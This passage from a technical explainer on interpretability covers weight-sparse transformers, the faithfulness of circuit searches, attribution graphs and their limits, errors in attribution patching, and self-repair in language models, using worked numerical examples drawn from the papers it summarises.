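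Infinitely many sums give the same weight matrix, so a decomposition can add up to the right weights and still be arbitrary. The case that it describes the model's own mechanisms therefore depends on the ablation tests. Decomposition also does not remove interference. Turner and colleagues point out that components in different layers still interact through the residual stream, so the virtual weights between them will have the same problem.

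### Training a model with few weights

The alternative is to prevent interference weights from forming during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Leo Gao argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this is a simple way to ensure there are no interference weights, though it makes training take much more compute.

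To test whether sparse models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that can do the task while every other unit is held at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

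One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in all, so someone could plausibly have worked out their function from the weights without knowing the task.

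A second circuit decides whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It measures depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. However, the circuit's components have well over a thousand connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without data from the task.

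Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They have begun training sparse models to imitate the internal activations of existing dense models.

### Can a small circuit be the wrong one?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated this work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. About 30 units were enough to get more than 95% of the answers right, compared with about 10 for the ordinary version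 of the task, which uses "he" and "she".

Some units also changed their function. One attention head attended strongly to the person's name in the complete model but evenly to the whole text in one circuit. Another unit was positive on male names in the complete model and negative on female names in the circuit.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second method. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that was almost always wrong on these same-gender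 sentences.

These circuits fail because searching for one is an extreme intervention. The search ablates nearly every unit at once and rewards any combination that gives the right answers, even one that never occurs in the undisturbed model. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems in that work, and explained that a search can find ablations whose errors happen to cancel. The commenter recommends ablating randomly or adversarially chosen sets of units, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular set being ablated.

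Drori criticizes the search, not sparse training. His criticism applies less directly to Gao and colleagues, who fixed the other units at their average activations. Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits, but he now suspects they were less faithful.

### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights and left the rest of the model unchanged, which avoided the search for circuits. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs that tried to specify those places, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".

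They tested each program by removing the weight everywhere except where the program indicated it mattered. To succeed, a program had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping the weight only in the other places had to restore no more than 25%. The program also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because one that applied everywhere would trivially pass the first test. The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a successful program, first on the text used to write the program and then under a strict test on ten new samples.

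| Model | Original text | New text, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and training text. The sparse one had about six times as many describable weights as the other. Gao and colleagues' model did better still, but it was trained on code, which may be easier to describe with short programs. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing it shifted some results by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

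Most of the non-zero weights failed the strict test even in the sparse models. Some may have a clear role that the programs couldn't express, because the programs mostly looked at one to three neighbouring tokens. The successful descriptions can be very specific. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active on numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. These descriptions give only the inputs on which a weight matters. They don't explain the neuron's effect, which also depends on its outgoing weights and on everything downstream.

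## Do direct effects traced on one prompt add up to the effect of an intervention?

Virtual weights are easier to interpret on a single prompt, because most features are inactive and can be ignored. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. An *attribution graph* maps the connections among the active features behind one output, and its edges are direct effects. The effect of switching a feature off is its total effect, and the edges don't always add up to that.

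### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start by running the model on the prompt and recording its activations. They then replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. On its own this substitute is too inaccurate, since even the largest version for the 18-layer model matched the model's top choice of next token on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore add a constant at each layer and token position to make up for the transcoder's error on this prompt. They also freeze two things at their recorded values:

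- the *attention patterns*, which set how much each head takes from each earlier token
- the *normalisation factors*, which rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it

On this prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same outputs as the original. The only nonlinear step left turns a feature's summed input into its activation.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error constants and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature to a target is

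edge = a × w

where a is the source's activation and w is its virtual weight to the target on this prompt. This w covers more than the virtual weights of the previous section. It includes routes through attention heads, which have become fixed linear connections now that the attention patterns are constants.

To find w, a program runs a backward pass from the target's encoder vector, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors. This gives the sensitivity of the target's summed input to every earlier point in the residual stream. The program then combines those sensitivities with the source's decoder vectors to get w. One backward pass covers all the edges into a target.

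Everything between source and target is now linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If the edges are 6, 3 and −2, the input is 7. Each edge is a direct effect, so removing the source of the first edge would lower the input by 6 if every other feature, attention pattern and normalisation factor stayed the same.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have edges to features that promote each word's initial, which in turn have edges to features that promote "DAG". The word features affect the output mostly through these chains, so their direct edges to the logit account for only part of their effect.

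### From edges to influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues need a measure of each node's overall importance. They take the absolute value of every edge in the matrix A, then divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that each edge becomes a share of its target's input. They then apply the path-sum formula for total effects, (I − A)⁻¹ − I, and call the resulting path sums *influence*.

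A small graph shows how influence can differ from a total effect. Features s, m and u have activations of 1, 4 and 1. Feature s feeds m with a weight of 4, and s, m and u feed a logit with weights of −20, 5 and 10.

| Edge | Activation × weight | Unsigned share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| s → m | 4 | 4/4 = 1 |
| s → logit | −20 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| m → logit | 20 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| u → logit | 10 | 10/50 = 0.2 |

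The logit is −20 + 20 + 10 = 10. Ablating each feature in turn, and letting m respond when s changes, gives the true total effects:

| Feature | Direct edge to logit | Influence on logit | Fall in logit when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | −20 | 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0 |
| m | 20 | 0.4 | 20 |
| u | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |

Feature s has the most influence, but removing it changes nothing because its two paths cancel. This mismatch comes from taking absolute values, not from the division. Dividing the signed edges by the logit's value of 10 gives shares of −2, 2 and 1, and the path sums are 0 for s, 2 for m and 1 for u. Multiplying these sums by 10 gives exactly the ablation effects.

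Signed shares are undefined when the edges into a node add up to 0, as the edges into the logit would without u. Unsigned shares are always defined, and the influences of the nodes with no inputs (here s and u) always add up to 1. Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In this example, that would give s an influence of 2/3, which is still wrong as a total effect.

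Influence is better understood as measuring how much of the computation passes through a node. This suits its main use, pruning the graph. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A feature like s belongs in an explanation of the logit even though ablating it has no effect.

### Testing the graphs with ablations

Complete cancellation is rare, so influence could still be a good guide in practice. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. The indirect paths therefore carry useful information.

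They also ablated features to measure their effects on later features. The Spearman correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good agreement, but the test used absolute values and ranks, so it didn't check whether the graph correctly predicted the direction or exact size of an effect. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a similar test on an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell], and found comparable agreement. Its 86 target features came from its own case studies, so they may not be typical.

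Some of the agreement arises because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns frozen during their ablations too. They point out that suppressing feature A is then almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on feature B, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The experiment mainly tests whether the change in B goes on to change feature C and the output.

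In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its linearised substitute, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two sets of effects was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), and the squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the change. As the errors compounded over later layers, the direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the frozen normalisation factors, which in the original model would adjust to the change.

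The case studies are consistent with this. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, reversing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. The features for the approximate size of the answer were mostly unaffected, as the graph implied. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the output was 91. The graph correctly identified which part of the computation would change, but not the exact result.

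### Direct edges that replace a chain

Cross-layer transcoders can also produce a direct edge where the original model has a chain. A feature that writes to later layers can replace computation that those layers do in the original model. Suppose the model computes a from x, and then b from a. A transcoder could use a single feature for x that writes both a and b. The graph would then give the right total effect of x on b but show it as direct. If a researcher changed a alone, b would change in the model but not in the graph.

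*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose method of computing logical functions is known. A cross-layer transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations and still matched the toy model's behaviour. According to a longer version on the forum LessWrong, the usual training penalty on having many active features can encourage this. That version also gives preliminary evidence that in real language models, cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

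Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a likely case themselves, with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders gave a graph with a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to follow, but it is missing the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appeared in the longer one. Short paths in a graph are therefore not evidence that the model itself works in few steps.

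### What frozen attention hides

In the original model, a feature can also affect later ones by changing where attention heads attend. An attribution graph leaves out these effects because it treats the attention patterns as constants.

For some prompts, this omits the most interesting part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output. These edges are correct direct effects, but they don't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of another word. The usual explanation is *induction*, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. Induction depends on the first "Aunt", but the graph omits its role in directing attention.

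Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before a head produces its attention pattern, it calculates a score for each earlier token. The score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features:

term = activation of a feature at the current token × activation of a feature at the earlier token × a fixed weight

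If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The terms, including bias and error terms, add up to the whole score, but the effects of removing each feature do not add up to the effect of removing both. Removing either feature lowers the score by 3, and so does removing both. This is the same interaction as in the earlier example Y = X × M.

The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, to show which scores matter for the output. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads links "Aunt" to the word after it, and features on "Sally" then mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle. The heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt favour names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only where those heads used them to calculate their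 scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for an aunt instead. This intervention would have no effect in the original kind of graph.

The researchers had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later heads attended to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped.

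The extension has two drawbacks. To trace each edge to particular heads, Kamath and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoder features, so the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. The method also explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern, where the softmax makes each token's share depend on every token's score. If one token scores 3 and two others score 0, the first gets 91% of the attention. If all three score 3, the first gets only 33%, although its own score is the same.

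### Features that are missing from the graph

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, but an intervention can switch on an inactive one. Suppose a feature receives −5 from one inhibitor and a total of 2 from its other sources. Its input is −3, so it is inactive and missing from the graph. Ablating the inhibitor raises the input to 2, so the feature becomes active and can affect everything downstream of it.

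Ameisen and colleagues found a real case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for people the model has information about suppress a group of "can't answer" features. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph for the Michael Jordan prompt alone would not have shown them. In a multi-organisation review of the field, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey list finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

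The review reports that several groups have reproduced the method on open models, with generally sensible results. It describes the graphs as "execution traces" for one prompt, so a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Error nodes often account for so much of a graph that researchers can't trace the important paths.

### Subtracting the indirect paths

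Stop-gradients block the indirect paths before differentiation, whereas an earlier method subtracted their effects afterwards. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to trace connections between sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A feature in the residual stream can affect one in the next layer directly or through the attention and MLP features in between. To isolate the direct effect, they took the total derivative and subtracted, for each intermediate feature, the product of the derivatives into and out of it.

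In Werbos's example, where z₁ has a total effect of 23 on z₃, this gives a direct effect of 23 − 4 × 5 = 3, the same as a stop-gradient on z₂. Marks and colleagues then multiplied the result by the change in the first feature and by the sensitivity of the output to the second. If the change is 2 and the sensitivity is 10, the edge is 3 × 2 × 10 = 60. Their edges therefore measure an effect on the model's output along one route, while Ameisen and colleagues' edges measure an effect on the next feature's input.

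The subtraction is safe in Pythia because the attention and MLP layers in each block run in parallel, so neither uses the other's output. In the more common design, the MLP layer also uses the attention layer's output, so subtracting products of total derivatives would remove the path through both layers twice. Hasegawa-Johnson's two forms of the chain rule avoid this double counting.

### When effects cancel in a gradient estimate

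Marks and colleagues needed total effects to choose which features to include. *Activation patching*, the swap of activations between prompts that Vig and colleagues used, measures total effects exactly but takes a separate run for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

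*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects with two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = change in the component's activation × derivative of the output with respect to it

This method uses the total derivative, so it includes the indirect paths, but it assumes the output changes at the same rate over the whole change in the activation. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways in which it misses important components. The first is *saturation*. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the activation barely affects the attention, so the derivative is close to zero, even though swapping in the other prompt's activation could shift the attention entirely to another token. Recalculating the attention step exactly, and using the derivative only for the later steps, fixes most of these cases.

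The second is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the derivative overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total, and the neuron falls far down the ranking.

The proposed remedy, GradDrop, puts a stop-gradient on each layer in turn, which removes the indirect effects through that layer and disrupts the cancellation. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This average no longer estimates the total effect, but it can identify components worth measuring exactly.

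In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so their indirect effects must have offset most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so the cancellation may have been among its indirect effects. Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation depended heavily on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs made GradDrop less useful.

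### How accurate are the estimates?

In these early tests, the estimates were generally good, though Marks and colleagues found some underestimates in the earliest layers. Larger tests have since found substantial errors, even for the most important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects, before and after the paper's proposed correction.

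| Task | Models | Attribution patching | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right one of two names | 5 | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Choosing a number greater than a given one | 4 | 7–44% | 7–23% (three models) |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The second prompt swapped a name in the first task but contained a random word in the other two, which may explain part of the difference between the tasks. It can't explain all of it, because the last two tasks both used a random word and facts were still much harder.

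The correction adds a term for curvature, half the second derivative times the square of the change. In the example Y = X × M with M = X, the output is X². At X = 0 the derivative is 0, so attribution patching estimates that moving X to 1 has no effect. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which is the true effect. For ReLU(X − 1) at X = 0, both derivatives are 0, so the corrected estimate still misses the effect of moving X above 1. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the change into steps and correct the estimate for each one.

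They also found that the errors came mainly from the network downstream of the component. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature that caused the errors (a correlation of 0.04), and using it as the correction made the estimates far worse. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. With the proper correction, it rose to 12th.

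Averaging over prompts doesn't remove these errors if they always have the same sign. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that a component's error tended to recur across prompts of the same task. This differs from the cancellation that Kramár and colleagues described, which varied from one prompt pair to another. But recurring errors are easier to correct. Measuring the effects exactly on some prompts and using the typical error to correct the rest cut the error in average effects on factual completion by 75–79%.

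Another approach replaces the ordinary derivatives with different rules for passing effects backwards. *RelP* (2025) tested one such method on the names task in eight models and found that it matched activation patching more closely than the standard estimate did, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Accuracy can also differ greatly between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, which was not significantly different from zero. Researchers therefore need to check their estimates against a sample of exact effects in each model they study.

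## Why can removing a component change the output less than its direct effect predicts?

The later heads that attended to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped are an example of *self-repair*, a change in later components that offsets the removal of an earlier one. Self-repair makes a component's total effect smaller than its direct effect. Researchers discovered it because they measure the two effects by different procedures, and the results disagreed.

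### Two ways to measure a component's importance

Researchers can calculate a component's direct effect on a logit without rerunning the model. The final residual stream is the sum of every component's output, and the last table of weights, the *unembedding*, turns it into logits. If the scale in the final normalisation step is held fixed at its value for this prompt, the calculation is linear, so researchers can apply it to each component's output separately. For example, suppose a head's output is (1, 2), the normalisation divides by 2, and the unembedding weights for "Mary" are (3, −1). The head then adds (1 × 3 − 2 × 1) / 2 = 0.5 to the logit for "Mary". Many papers call this method *direct logit attribution*.

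Researchers measure the total effect by ablating the component and recomputing everything after it. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be larger, because ablation removes the component's direct contribution and may also break later components that depend on it.

In this invented example, head A comes before heads B and C. The table gives each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer.

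| Component | Intact model | Head A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Head C | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Head A's direct effect predicts that removing it will lower the logit by 2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Here it is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Head B contributes 1.0 of this by raising the answer's logit more, and head C contributes 0.4 by lowering it less. Both kinds of response occur in real models.

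### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, a task called *indirect object identification*. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John at a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, the *name movers*, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the model still did well because other heads, the *backup name movers*, copied the name instead.

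In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this exchange. The table gives each group's direct contribution to the *margin*, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

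The margin falls by 0.28 instead of 2.52. The heads known as backups account for about half of the difference (1.11), and the other 133 heads account for 1.16.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and repeated the test with 15 such prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, but noted that ablation still does some harm on average.

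The late MLP layers also responded to the ablation, lowering the logit of the most likely token by less than they did in the intact model. The model was trained without *dropout*, which switches off random units during training and so encourages redundancy. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

### Copy suppression

Two of the 133 other heads in GPT-2 Small had seemed puzzling because they consistently pushed the prediction away from the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained the main one, head 7 in layer 10 (written 10.7). If earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier components predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed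 everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary text.

Copy suppression produces self-repair as a side effect. Head 10.7 suppresses the right answer, "Mary", when the name movers copy it. Ablating the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the head lowers the right answer less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct contribution before and after the ablation, and attributed 39% of the self-repair to head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10.

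McDougall and colleagues examined the weights through which the name movers' output affects where later heads attend. When the name movers copy a name, the two suppressing heads attend to it more and the backups attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the suppressing heads attend to the name less and the backups attend to it more. Both changes favor the right answer, because the suppressing heads suppress the name they attend to and the backups copy it.

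This explains the direction of the backup heads' responses but not all of their detail. The researchers edited what these heads receive from the name movers, removing the part that directly represents the predicted name. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they must respond to something else in the name movers' output.

### Repair on ordinary text

Both of these early studies used narrow sets of prompts, so Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and replaced each head's output with that head's output on unrelated text. They focused on the 2% of tokens where a head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so ablating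 a useful head improved the prediction.

LayerNorm causes some of this repair without involving any other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it. If the new scale enlarges the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling has repaired 0.29. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%.

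Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to the MLP layers, where a few neurons erase what earlier components have written. When an ablation removes the earlier output, these neurons erase less. Different neurons do this on different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

Not every head has an effective replacement. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They found these heads by multiplying the weight matrices along a short path from an input token, through the head, to the logits, which gives the head's direct effect when it attends to that token. A separate experiment showed that the heads are necessary for continuing numbered lists, so later components don't fully make up for their loss on that task.

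For head 10.7, unlike the name movers, the direct effect is a reasonable guide to the total effect. McDougall and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, most of the head's effect on the model's loss came through the direct path to the logits.

### Finding backups that look irrelevant

Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers and looking for heads that changed. Gong and colleagues asked whether anyone could have found them in the intact model, and proved that this is sometimes impossible with measurements of single components. Their proof uses a case like this one, where p is the main component and b is its backup:

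y = p + (1 − p) × b

In the intact model, p and b are both 1, so y is 1. Setting b to 0 leaves y at 1, and the derivative of y with respect to b is 1 − p = 0. Both results would be the same if b weren't connected to y. But if p is 0, setting b to 0 changes y from 1 to 0.

Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed. It ranks heads by how much the second effect exceeds the first. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking by ordinary ablation did so 60% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

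Ablating just any three heads does not expose the backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. When they ablated these sets instead of the name movers, the method did slightly worse than guessing, at 40%.

Head 10.6 is one of the backups. In the intact model, it already attends strongly to the correct name but adds only 0.07 to the margin. Removing the name movers raises its contribution to 0.21, while the contribution of a random head used for comparison stays near zero.

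The backups' larger contribution after the ablation doesn't prove that they protect the answer, so Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. This is about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contributions had grown, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

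### Repair or standing opposition?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components oppose an earlier one all the time, and that ablating the earlier one merely ends this opposition. The paper disputes the implication of words such as "backup" and "repair" that a component waits until something fails.

A single ablation can't distinguish these accounts because it tests only one level of damage. A component that switches on after a failure should not respond until the damage reaches some threshold, while one that always opposes the damaged component should weaken in proportion to the damage. To distinguish them, Ahmad and colleagues gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on its verdict. They then gradually moved those neurons from their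 activation on one statement towards their activation on the other. On their scale, a *dose* of 1 is the original activation, 0 is halfway and −1 is the other statement's activation.

For most of the later units they tested, the contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

For example, a unit with a baseline of −0.5 and a slope of −1.5 contributes −2 in the intact model, −0.5 at the halfway point and 1 after a complete swap. It seems to switch from opposing the output to supporting it, but it has the same baseline and slope throughout.

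Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two intermediate doses fairly well. A later unit's slope tended to be steeper when the weights it reads through more closely matched the direction the main neuron writes in. The match could not predict whether the slope was positive or negative.

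On the names task in GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues changed two of the name movers and examined ten later heads. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. Head 10.6, the backup that Gong and colleagues highlight, had a slope of −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The two results for head 10.6 are compatible because Gong and colleagues deleted three name movers and measured the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped the activations of two and measured its total effect.

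Gong and colleagues' own data support a gradual response. They removed the name movers' output a quarter at a time and measured how much ablating a backup lowered the margin at each step. The average drop was 0.047 with nothing removed, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as they removed each further quarter. These increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold.

But a straight line doesn't show that a component opposes the answer in the intact model. In the example y = p + (1 − p) × b, the backup's contribution is 1 − p, which is a straight line with a negative slope. The contribution is zero when p is 1, so this backup fits the rule even though it is completely dormant. Ahmad and colleagues would also call a head with a baseline of 0.3 and a slope of −0.2 a "counterweight", although it would support the answer at every dose from 1 to −1, less strongly when the main component is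 active.

The real backups resemble this last case. As a group, they add 0.57 to the margin before any ablation, but the name movers limit this contribution by drawing the backups' attention away from the right name. This restraint is already present in the intact model. Head 10.7, by contrast, opposes the answer itself, so the standing-opposition account fits it much better. Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that self-repair doesn't need a mechanism that switches on only after damage, but release of suppression explains only part of self-repair.

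### Separating the channels of repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair on the names task into parts. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and compared the loss of direct contribution with the actual fall in the margin. They assigned the difference to three channels:

- *suppression release*, when copy-suppression heads oppose the answer less
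- the *backup response*, the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers
- the change in the final normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from suppression release, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalisation. The copy-suppression heads reduced the margin by 0.41 logits in the intact model, so the ablation removed most of their effect. These figures are an accounting breakdown that depends on identifying the suppressors correctly, because the release from any suppressor the researchers missed would be counted in the backup response.

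In a further experiment on Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues separated the channels by removing the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads opposed the answer less, as they had after a full ablation. The backups' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although it had risen after a full ablation. This suggests that the backups in these models respond to wider changes in the computation and not simply to the missing input. In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues found weights that connect the name movers directly to the backups' attention, so the mechanism may differ between models.

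Gupta and colleagues also held heads at their original outputs to prevent them from responding. The table gives the lost direct contribution and the resulting fall in the margin, both in logits, for three sizes of Pythia. A negative fall means the margin grew.

| Model | Direct contribution lost | Normal response | Backups held | Backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
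| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 1B model, holding the backups fixed barely changes the effect of removing the component, but holding the suppressors fixed as well produces the full loss that the direct effect predicts. This suggests that when only the backups are held fixed, the suppressors make up for most of what the backups would have done, so holding one group fixed at a time understates its importance. The result would be hard to explain if the two groups acted independently and their effects simply added.

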